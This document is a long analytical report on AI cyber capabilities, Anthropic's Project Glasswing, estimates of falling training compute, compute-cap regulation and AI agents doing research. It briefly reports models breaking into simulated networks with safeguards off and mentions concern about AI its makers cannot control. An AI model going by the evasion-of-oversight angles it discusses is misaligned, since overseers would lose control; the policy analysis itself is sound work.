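The largest trial so far of giving defenders a head start began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix important software first. In June it added about 150 more organisations, some of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

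*Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free AI use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, and that it raised fewer false alarms.

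Outsiders can follow the fixes only in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026) gives these totals for all its Claude models, as of November 2:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
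| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

After almost seven months, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. A patch protects only users who install it. Anthropic had already acknowledged in May that some maintainers were asking it to slow down.

A harsher assessment by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted just 217 fixes. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen attributed the difference to VulnCheck counting only entries that Anthropic's public register marks as "fixed", and noted that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data. Cornelißen added that the totals omit repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Companies can usually patch their own code faster than volunteers can,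 so the open-source figures probably understate what Glasswing achieved.

VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess. Checking findings before sending them to maintainers helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. But someone has to do that checking, and Anthropic's own reviewers can't keep up.

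VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The number would also be low if giving defenders a head start had worked. None of these figures shows whether Glasswing has prevented attacks.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The public therefore can't properly check a programme like this until most of its work is done.

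Defenders may not have much longer than they have already had. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag roughly as long as Glasswing had been running when Anthropic counted 629 patches. The attacks they must prepare for are also getting better. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run.

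### When a warning isn't enough

Software is a favourable case for defenders, because a maintainer can write one patch and send it to millions of machines, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxin designed with a fairly weak AI model. Even a much better model might not find a cure, so defenders would gain little from a lead of several years.

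Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to obtain now. This is a good answer as long as they remain hard to obtain. But an attacker needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders, and better AI may replace some of the practical skill.

Pilz and colleagues don't rely on adaptation when an ability strongly favours attackers or a model is impossible to control. They think governments may then have to stop the ability or model from spreading, possibly with moratoria on particular areas of research, and they want governments to prepare these powers in advance.

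Toner also sees limits. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

### A small team that arrives first

In the model, large developers reach new abilities first because efficiency gains spread to everyone. But a small team with a secret method could move ahead if its efficiency gain outweighed the largest developer's extra compute. No large company would then have tested an AI system with the new ability, so nobody could warn the government or give defenders early access, and the world might learn of the ability only when someone used it.

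Defences already in place, such as DNA screening and offline backups, would still help if a small team made a breakthrough, because they work the same way whoever built the attacker's AI. Part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case is that one breakthrough in cheap training could destabilise a regime based on nonproliferation, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had invested in resilience. But such defences cover only dangers people have already thought of, and nobody can patch flaws that only the team's model can find.

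If the method leaked, large developers could run it on far bigger clusters and might regain the lead. That would probably take weeks or months, but Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI could go from obscure to superhuman within about a week.

Byrnes also worries about AI that its own makers can't control, whereas Toner's argument covers only people who misuse AI. Toner notes that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work in that case.

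## How fast the computing power needed has fallen, and why

Toner's adaptation buffer and the compute thresholds in current law both depend on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to a February 2026 review by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter. Researchers also disagree about the cause, which largely determines whether a team with few chips benefits.

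### Two ways to measure the fall

One way to measure the fall is to pick a level of capability and track the compute needed to reach it over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this using a scale that combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. They divided the scale into narrow, overlapping bands. In each band they started with the earliest model that had a known compute figure, then kept only later models that used less compute than any before them. A line through these models' compute figures gives the yearly fall.

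This method assumes very little, but each line rests on a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. Ho and colleagues' estimates for different bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They also give an example of how misleading the method can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly but used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold fall in one month continued for a year, the total fall would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

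The other method is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. The main one that Ho and colleagues used is

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and *b* stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. To find *k*, they looked at families of models that one company had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. With that fixed, they worked out *b* for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of that size is worth as much as multiplying compute by

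e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed was falling about sixfold a year.

This uses more of the data, but the answer depends heavily on *k*. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a 4-fold fall each year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give a 20-fold fall, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the two differ so much. They also had to assume that *k* never changes, so that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a huge one, and they say they lack the data to test this.

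Both methods lack data because few developers publish their training compute, and almost none say how much they use in the later stages of training. Both also rely mostly on benchmarks. If developers train their models to do well on those tests, the computing power needed will appear to fall faster than it really does.

### The estimates so far

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and eight other researchers. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by errors in predicting text rather than by benchmark scores. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error rate had halved about every eight months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

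Their model assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be right and could bias the result. If the companies with the best algorithms also collect the most data, the model understates progress in algorithms, because it counts some of that progress as an effect of data. But a company with excellent algorithms might decide that it can win with less data, in which case the model overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

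Whitfill doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, but notes that errors in the 2024 model fell much less steeply with more data (an exponent of about 0.04) than in controlled experiments (about 0.37). The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. If the whole result were off by that much, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho's team had attributed the difference to the size of the models in its data.

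Aaron Scher, who also worked on the treaty that would restrict research, made a much higher estimate in 2025 of how fast the compute needed to match an existing score falls. Matching a score is easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows the result is possible and may be able to train on a stronger model's outputs. Scher traced the compute behind a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold.

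The average is higher partly because one of the lines falls 30,000-fold a year. That line starts with Grok 3, whose score Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. A critic objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The critic argued that their developers had apparently used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any ordinary model that followed would look like a breakthrough. Scher removed both models and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the method overstated progress. The median is the safer number to use, since removing the two models barely changed it.

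| Estimate | Fall per year | Range | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, tracing scores | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | 2 years |
| Scher's overall guess for catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 years |
| Anson Ho's overall guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2 years |

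Anson Ho's guess includes the later stages of training, which the older estimates mostly leave out. Ho thinks the range has an 80% chance of containing the true figure. In the Epoch AI review, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks the fall is probably several-fold a year, because different methods lead to that conclusion. Comparing two models directly gives a similar result, a fall of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

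### Many small improvements and one large one

If the computing power needed fell tenfold every year, it would fall a millionfold in six years. Ho points out that about six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, and that their designs don't look a million times different. If researchers had been steadily finding better algorithms, it should be possible to list them, measure the gain from each and multiply the gains together.

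Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The two biggest gains, 1.87-fold each, came from a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and from rescaling the signals before each layer of the network instead of after it. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17-fold. Changing how the size of the parameter adjustments varies during training made less than 5% difference. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, had also worked on the 2024 paper.

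The gains were even smaller in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.43-fold loss. Testing an old part in a new design makes the new part look more valuable than it was. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

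The changes tested in these experiments accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in total. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from other researchers' papers that everything they hadn't tested added less than another 10-fold. Their combined estimate was therefore under 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 paper.

#### The transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by changing the size of the training runs. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text in order and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can compare any word directly with the words before it. They trained both designs on ordinary web text at several sizes up to 29 million parameters. To reach the same error, the LSTM needed roughly 6 times as much compute as the transformer at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 ×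 10^16 FLOP.

This is a scale-dependent improvement, and the curves they fitted show how fast it grows. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model makes some errors. Above that minimum, the error of each design falls as a power of compute *C*:

transformer error ∝ C^−0.093

LSTM error ∝ C^−0.067

To match a transformer trained with *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.44. Starting from 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP, eight more tenfold increases give

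6.3 × 2.44^8 ≈ 8,000

at 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues put the typical leading model of 2025 slightly higher, at 2 × 10^23, and added a 2-fold gain for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each word. Their total was 21,400-fold.

The second scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake about how to spend extra compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending it mostly on bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that data and model size should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction makes almost no difference at around 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed nearly 10-fold at the 2025 scale. Measured in powers of ten, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 91% of the total reduction they estimated.

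The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives a 6,930-fold total reduction in the computing power needed over the years that the 2024 paper covered, compared with the 2024 paper's 22,000-fold. That leaves a factor of about three for better data and anything else the experiments missed.

#### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 FLOP is extrapolated across six powers of ten. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. A later revision of the paper lowered the total for 2023 to 3,360-fold and tested how sensitive it is to the gap between the two slopes. Changing that gap by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Most of the gain still depended on scale in every version tested.

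Many people have spent years tuning transformers, but nobody has done the same for large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The 2-fold figure for mixture of experts looks too low. In the LessWrong discussion *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one reader points to a study that implies 3- to 6-fold, depending on what fraction of the model is active. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies, one with a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other with a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with compute, which would make mixture of experts a third scale-dependent improvement.

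### Progress without new inventions

If this account is right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from buying more chips. Byrnes gives an illustration in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the field switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled up for seven years. Efficiency measured against the LSTM would improve every year, even though nobody had invented anything since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with their own numbers. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers.

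Forethought calculates how much the two scale-dependent improvements would have helped if nobody had scaled up. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 falls to 155-fold, almost all of it from the original switch to transformers.

But scale-dependence can't explain all of the fall in compute. It makes an old invention more valuable on larger runs, but it doesn't keep lowering the compute needed for a fixed level of capability. If it were the whole explanation, then once every developer used transformers, a given score should take about the same compute in 2025 as in 2023. Scher's lines track the compute needed for fixed scores through those years, when nearly all the models were transformers, and they fall steeply.

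### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the missing factor is mostly data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which does far better on benchmarks than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 even though their designs and training methods are nearly identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In Millidge's view, these exercises prepared Qwen3 for what benchmarks test, while Llama 2 may be better on ordinary web text, which they don't test.

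Companies also pay a lot for data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that sell human-written examples and answers, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion. Experts such as doctors do much of this work, writing out problems and their reasoning. Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence for the overall claim, and proposes testing it by training an old design and a new one on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the change in design or in data matters more.

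*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment very close to this one. It combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the newest dataset filtered a far larger collection of web pages with a program trained to recognise useful text. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain, while better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

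These results support Millidge, but only for small models. According to the essay, a small model can't hold much, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large model can learn from good text even when it is mixed with mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. Forethought cites a paper which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until unfiltered text works best. These data gains may therefore shrink with scale, while the transformer's advantage grows. The tests were also fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiment left out artificial data, expert-written data and the later stages of training.

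Improving the recipe and data together raised efficiency in these runs by a modest 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Byrnes found a similar rate when checking a different project. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Of that 600-fold fall, Byrnes attributes 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better algorithms and 2.5-fold to software that uses the chips better. By this split, which is a guess, the fall without cheaper hardware is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

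Careful comparisons at small scale find that the computing power needed falls less than 2-fold a year, while studies of real models find 3-fold to 20-fold. Part of the difference probably arises because the gains depend on scale, and part arises because the small experiments left things out. They mainly left out reasoning, which Epoch AI credits with a gain of about 10-fold on some benchmarks, and training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation. Compute figures for a distilled model usually don't include the compute that went into the stronger model, so the fall looks larger than it is. The fall also depends on somebody having trained the stronger model first.

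### What a team with few chips would gain

Suppose a small team invents a method that improves with scale as the transformer did. The team has enough computing power for a run of 10^20 FLOP, about three days on one H100. A large developer that learned of the method could use it in a run of 10^26 FLOP. The method's advantage grows 2.44-fold with each tenfold increase in computing power, so the large developer's gain would be about 200 times the team's (2.44^6). To take the lead, the team would need to keep the method secret and get many more chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress of this kind has benefited large developers more than small ones.

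The team would at least know that it had found something, because a sixfold advantage is easy to measure at 10^15 FLOP, which a single gaming graphics card could perform in a few minutes. The transformer's history only partly supports the objection that any new method would first work on an enormous cluster, because a tiny experiment can show that a method is better, even though the thousandfold advantage appears only in large runs.

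Scale-dependence would also make limits on compute more effective. Forethought argues that if most of the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assumed in their treaty depended on growing compute, a firm cap on training runs would stay effective for longer and governments would have less reason to ban research. By the same logic, letting compute grow would make progress in algorithms harder to slow. The proposal *AI 2040* would do both, allowing training runs to grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. Forethought doubts this could work, because even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold today, so somebody would soon notice the advantage.

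This argument is stronger for frontier capabilities than for a fixed dangerous capability. A cap on computing power stops anyone from using a new method at a larger scale, but it doesn't stop people from using better data to reach a capability that earlier models already had. Forethought also accepts that most of its evidence concerns the first stage of training.

If data is the main cause, a small team's prospects depend on who owns the data. Anyone can download filtered web text, and the small experiments suggest that small models gain the most from it. Exercises written by doctors and mathematicians cost money, and companies rarely share them. A team could get similar material by questioning a stronger model, but it would then be following the best models and would have trouble overtaking them. A regulator watching only chips would miss these routes to progress, so it would also have to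 watch datasets and access to the best models.

Byrnes expects a kind of AI that learns with little or no human data, so the data explanation would hardly apply to it. By his estimate, better core algorithms have improved the efficiency of transformers less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the Chinchilla correction. He takes this as a sign, though not strong evidence, that once researchers find the right approach, they soon get close to the best it can do. This fits his expectation of a sudden jump.

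LessWrong readers discussing Gundlach's paper disagreed about how much the next invention might matter. One thought that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody could predict the effect of a third. Another replied that both changes had been fairly minor when introduced and became important because spending on chips kept growing. Both readers may be right, since two cases are too few to rule out a third change that works well on a small cluster from the start.

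### The experiment that would help most

Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the crossed experiment on far larger runs. They would train an old and a new recipe on old and new data, at several amounts of compute up to at least 10^23 FLOP. If the new recipe's advantage kept growing with compute, developers with large clusters would get most of the benefit. If the new data kept its 12-fold advantage, small teams with access to that data would share in the gains. At $2 per chip-hour, a 10^23 FLOP run costs about $140,000, so the four combinations at the largest size would cost roughly $560,000, plus tuning.

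That version would still not measure the effect of distillation. Adding a third comparison, with and without training text from a stronger model, would double the number of runs, but it would show how much of the fall in computing power needed since 2023 a small team could have achieved without relying on anyone else's large cluster.

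## Whether a breakthrough can be found with little computing power

Researchers can discover a method on one machine even if it is useful only on a huge cluster. Discovery compute is the computing power they use to find a method and show that it works, including what they use on failed attempts. Exploitation compute is the computing power needed to get the method's full benefit. A limit on large training runs directly restricts exploitation, but it slows discovery only if researchers' experiments are large too.

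### What 36 innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much compute it takes to develop such innovations. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how fast the hardware was, because some work needs many chips at once but little total compute. Nine of the innovations took a negligible amount of compute. Most of those nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole model.

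The innovation that needed the most computing power, training a model to predict several words ahead, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/260 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York. Two-thirds of the innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the proposed treaty would start reviewing individual training runs. Most of these totals cover many separate runs, so a regulator watching single runs would have noticed even fewer of the innovations.

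Barnett then estimated that even strict caps on compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, whether they limited researchers to eight H100s or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

The estimate for eight H100s is probably a little too high. Thirteen of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure, and nine of those thirteen took so much compute that eight H100s would have needed almost eight months or longer. If the cap had blocked all nine, between a third and a half of the innovations would still have been possible.

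Which innovations the cap blocks matters as much as how many. The ones that clearly exceeded it were all ways to run big training jobs more efficiently, mostly by spreading them over many chips, so a team with eight chips has little use for them. The transformer and AdamW, a widely used optimizer, fit easily under the cap.

Discovery is getting more expensive, though. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. Both grew faster than chips got cheaper, so researchers were spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

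The figures understate how much computing power researchers used, because they leave out unpublished failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method holds up in large models. But these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly, so they may have used more than they needed. Barnett also couldn't include innovations that companies keep secret, and left out reinforcement learning.

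### Gains that appear only in large runs

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's group at the University of Chicago reached a conclusion more reassuring to supporters of compute limits. The group distinguished compute-independent advances, which help training runs of any size, from compute-dependent ones, which give little or no benefit until the run is large.

The group tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the original. Three compute-independent advances together gave a 3.5-fold efficiency gain: layer normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network), rotary embeddings (which represent word order) and FlashAttention (which computes the same result with less memory traffic). Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no training gain at this size, although several large models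 have used it.

Josephson reports gains of 10- to 50-fold or more from compute-dependent advances, but these figures come from other researchers' papers, not the group's own tests. Josephson guesses that such advances account for about 99% of the total gain so far, nearly all of it from the transformer and its variants. If this is right, researchers without large clusters would miss the most important discoveries.

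The transformer is an awkward example for that argument. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The inventors trained every model on one machine with eight P100s, which together had less than a tenth the speed of a single H100. The transformer's advantage is also visible in Gundlach's tiny runs. Developers needed enormous clusters to exploit the transformer, but not to discover it. Even multi-query attention came from a 2019 paper that tested mostly small models, although finding out how useful it was took scale.

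Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson called this a fair point but answered that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A small team can rent dozens of H100s, so if dozens are enough, anyone with a moderate budget could still find a breakthrough, even if Josephson is right.

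### Four past breakthroughs

The table compares four well-known cases with the strictest limits discussed so far, which are the treaty's 10^22 FLOP for a training run and 16 H100-equivalents for a cluster. AlexNet was the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in neural networks. The first GPT showed that a transformer trained on ordinary text could then learn many language tasks.

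| Breakthrough | Team | Compute | Host | Would a compute monitor have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 authors | About 5 × 10^17 FLOP, on two gaming graphics cards | University of Toronto | No |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 authors | 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips | Google | No |
| First GPT, 2018 | 4 authors | Under 10^20 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips | OpenAI | No |
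| Reasoning models (o1), 2024 | Over 200 people credited | Undisclosed, on top of a large existing model | OpenAI | Yes |

One H100 could now repeat AlexNet's training in about 20 minutes, the transformer experiments in a little over a day and the first GPT's training in under three days. Setting the limits lower to suit older chips wouldn't have helped much. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, with thousands of times as much compute as the transformer experiments used. A regulator who used compute to identify that year's most important AI work would have chosen AlphaGo Zero over the transformer.

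Reasoning models are different because the method needs a capable model to start from. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho suggests that training a model like GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, even if somebody had thought of it. Someone monitoring computing power would have seen OpenAI's large clusters, but not the idea of training models to reason. Anyone can now download a capable model to start from, and DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning stage at about $294,000.

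Whether a spending test would catch a breakthrough also depends on where it is made. A $1 billion research spending test would have covered Google in 2017, but not a university laboratory or the OpenAI of 2018. But the three older methods gave modest results at first, and their inventors published them. By 2020, OpenAI was training GPT-3 with more than 3,000 times the compute of the first GPT. A monitor that missed the discovery would have had about two years before anyone exploited it on that scale, whereas Byrnes's scenario is dangerous because it allows no such delay.

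### Magic's $0.5 million model

The start-up Magic has shown that repeating a method can cost far less than finding it. In September 2026 it announced that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the version before any reinforcement learning) with about 50 times less training compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (Magic, 2026) gives 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP for Magic's model and 9.67 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's. Magic's run cost about $0.5 million, and about 50 H100s could complete it in 90 days.

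Magic measured how well the models predict text they haven't trained on, in bits per byte. The better a model's predictions, the fewer bits it takes to store each byte of the text. Both models scored 0.202 on private computer code. Magic's model was slightly worse on recent research papers (0.407 against DeepSeek's 0.404) and better on worked solutions to maths problems (0.647 against 0.678). Magic then fitted a curve to its own runs to estimate how much compute its method would need to match DeepSeek's scores. The estimated saving was 48-fold on code, 45-fold on papers and 127-fold on maths solutions.

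Predicting text well is a good but imperfect sign of ability. After brief reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a private set of hard competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%. Magic presumes that DeepSeek used far more reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but it means that $0.5 million bought a model equal to DeepSeek's base model, not to its finished product.

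Some of the saving probably comes from the choice of data. The saving was 120-fold on computer science papers but only 21-fold on mathematics papers, and Magic deliberately favours code and AI research over subjects such as local news. The comparison also leaves out the best models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their base models. Magic cites figures suggesting that the newer Chinese model Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would reduce Magic's advantage on code from 31-fold over Kimi K2 to about 12-fold over Kimi K3. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether those companies have methods as good as Magic's.

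The $0.5 million does not include the cost of finding the method. Magic lists three earlier generations of its model, which together took 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40 times as much as the run in the headline and two-thirds of what DeepSeek used. At the price Magic gives for its largest current run, about $4 million for 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, the earlier generations would have cost about $16 million, before salaries and small experiments. The biggest of them would have needed more than 1,200 H100s running for 90 days, and a cloud provider would notice a customer of that size.

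Magic's account of its work explains why it needed large runs. Its first attempts to scale up kept failing, so it spent a long time fixing bugs and making training stable. The efficiency gain came from tens of separate changes to the model's design, the optimizer, the training objective and the data. Magic had tried ideas on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a tiny language model as quickly as possible, but found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. It also found that it could delete some standard features without harming large models.

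This looks more like Hanson's picture of many small insights than Yudkowsky's picture of a few deep ones. But it happened at Magic, which says it is probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models. A thief or departing employee who took the finished recipe could repeat the result for a small fraction of what the company spent.

### Agents as research staff

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could change how many people a discovery takes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

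AI agents already do a lot of work, but it is hard to tell how much faster research is going. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that the ratio in its title counts the hours agents run, not what they discover. OpenAI said in a September post, *Research acceleration*, that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity. People at OpenAI still choose which ideas to pursue.

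#### A contest with a known answer

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out compute, tested how well agents can do research alone. It set 18 models to work on a version of the nanoGPT contest in which the aim is to improve the optimizer, so that a small model reaches a fixed error in fewer training steps. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs, some of them unfinished. These are the best results for four of the models:

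| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 days, unfinished |

Fable 5 ran 811 experiments to get there. No agent beat the human record, but getting four-fifths of the way in nine days without help is impressive. The contest suits agents because the goal is fixed and every experiment produces a clear score. But Magic found that lessons from this contest often fail in large models, so an agent could win it without finding anything a large developer would want.

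Agents have a harder job without a clear score. In *autoresearch for data*, Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to find the best mix of training data for a small model that handles images and text. Their two scoring methods ranked different runs first, so a person still had to decide what counted as success.

#### Replacing staff with chips

Agents run on chips, and so do the experiments they start. A small team that uses agents to do the work of a large one might therefore need a large cluster, which would make the team visible to overseers again.

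By OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough to rent 50 H100s around the clock at $2 per chip-hour. The real number of chips is probably lower, since list prices include the seller's profit. By the same calculation, a team of eight would use the equivalent of at most 400 H100s, while OpenAI's heaviest users, at up to $23,000 a day, would each use up to about 480.

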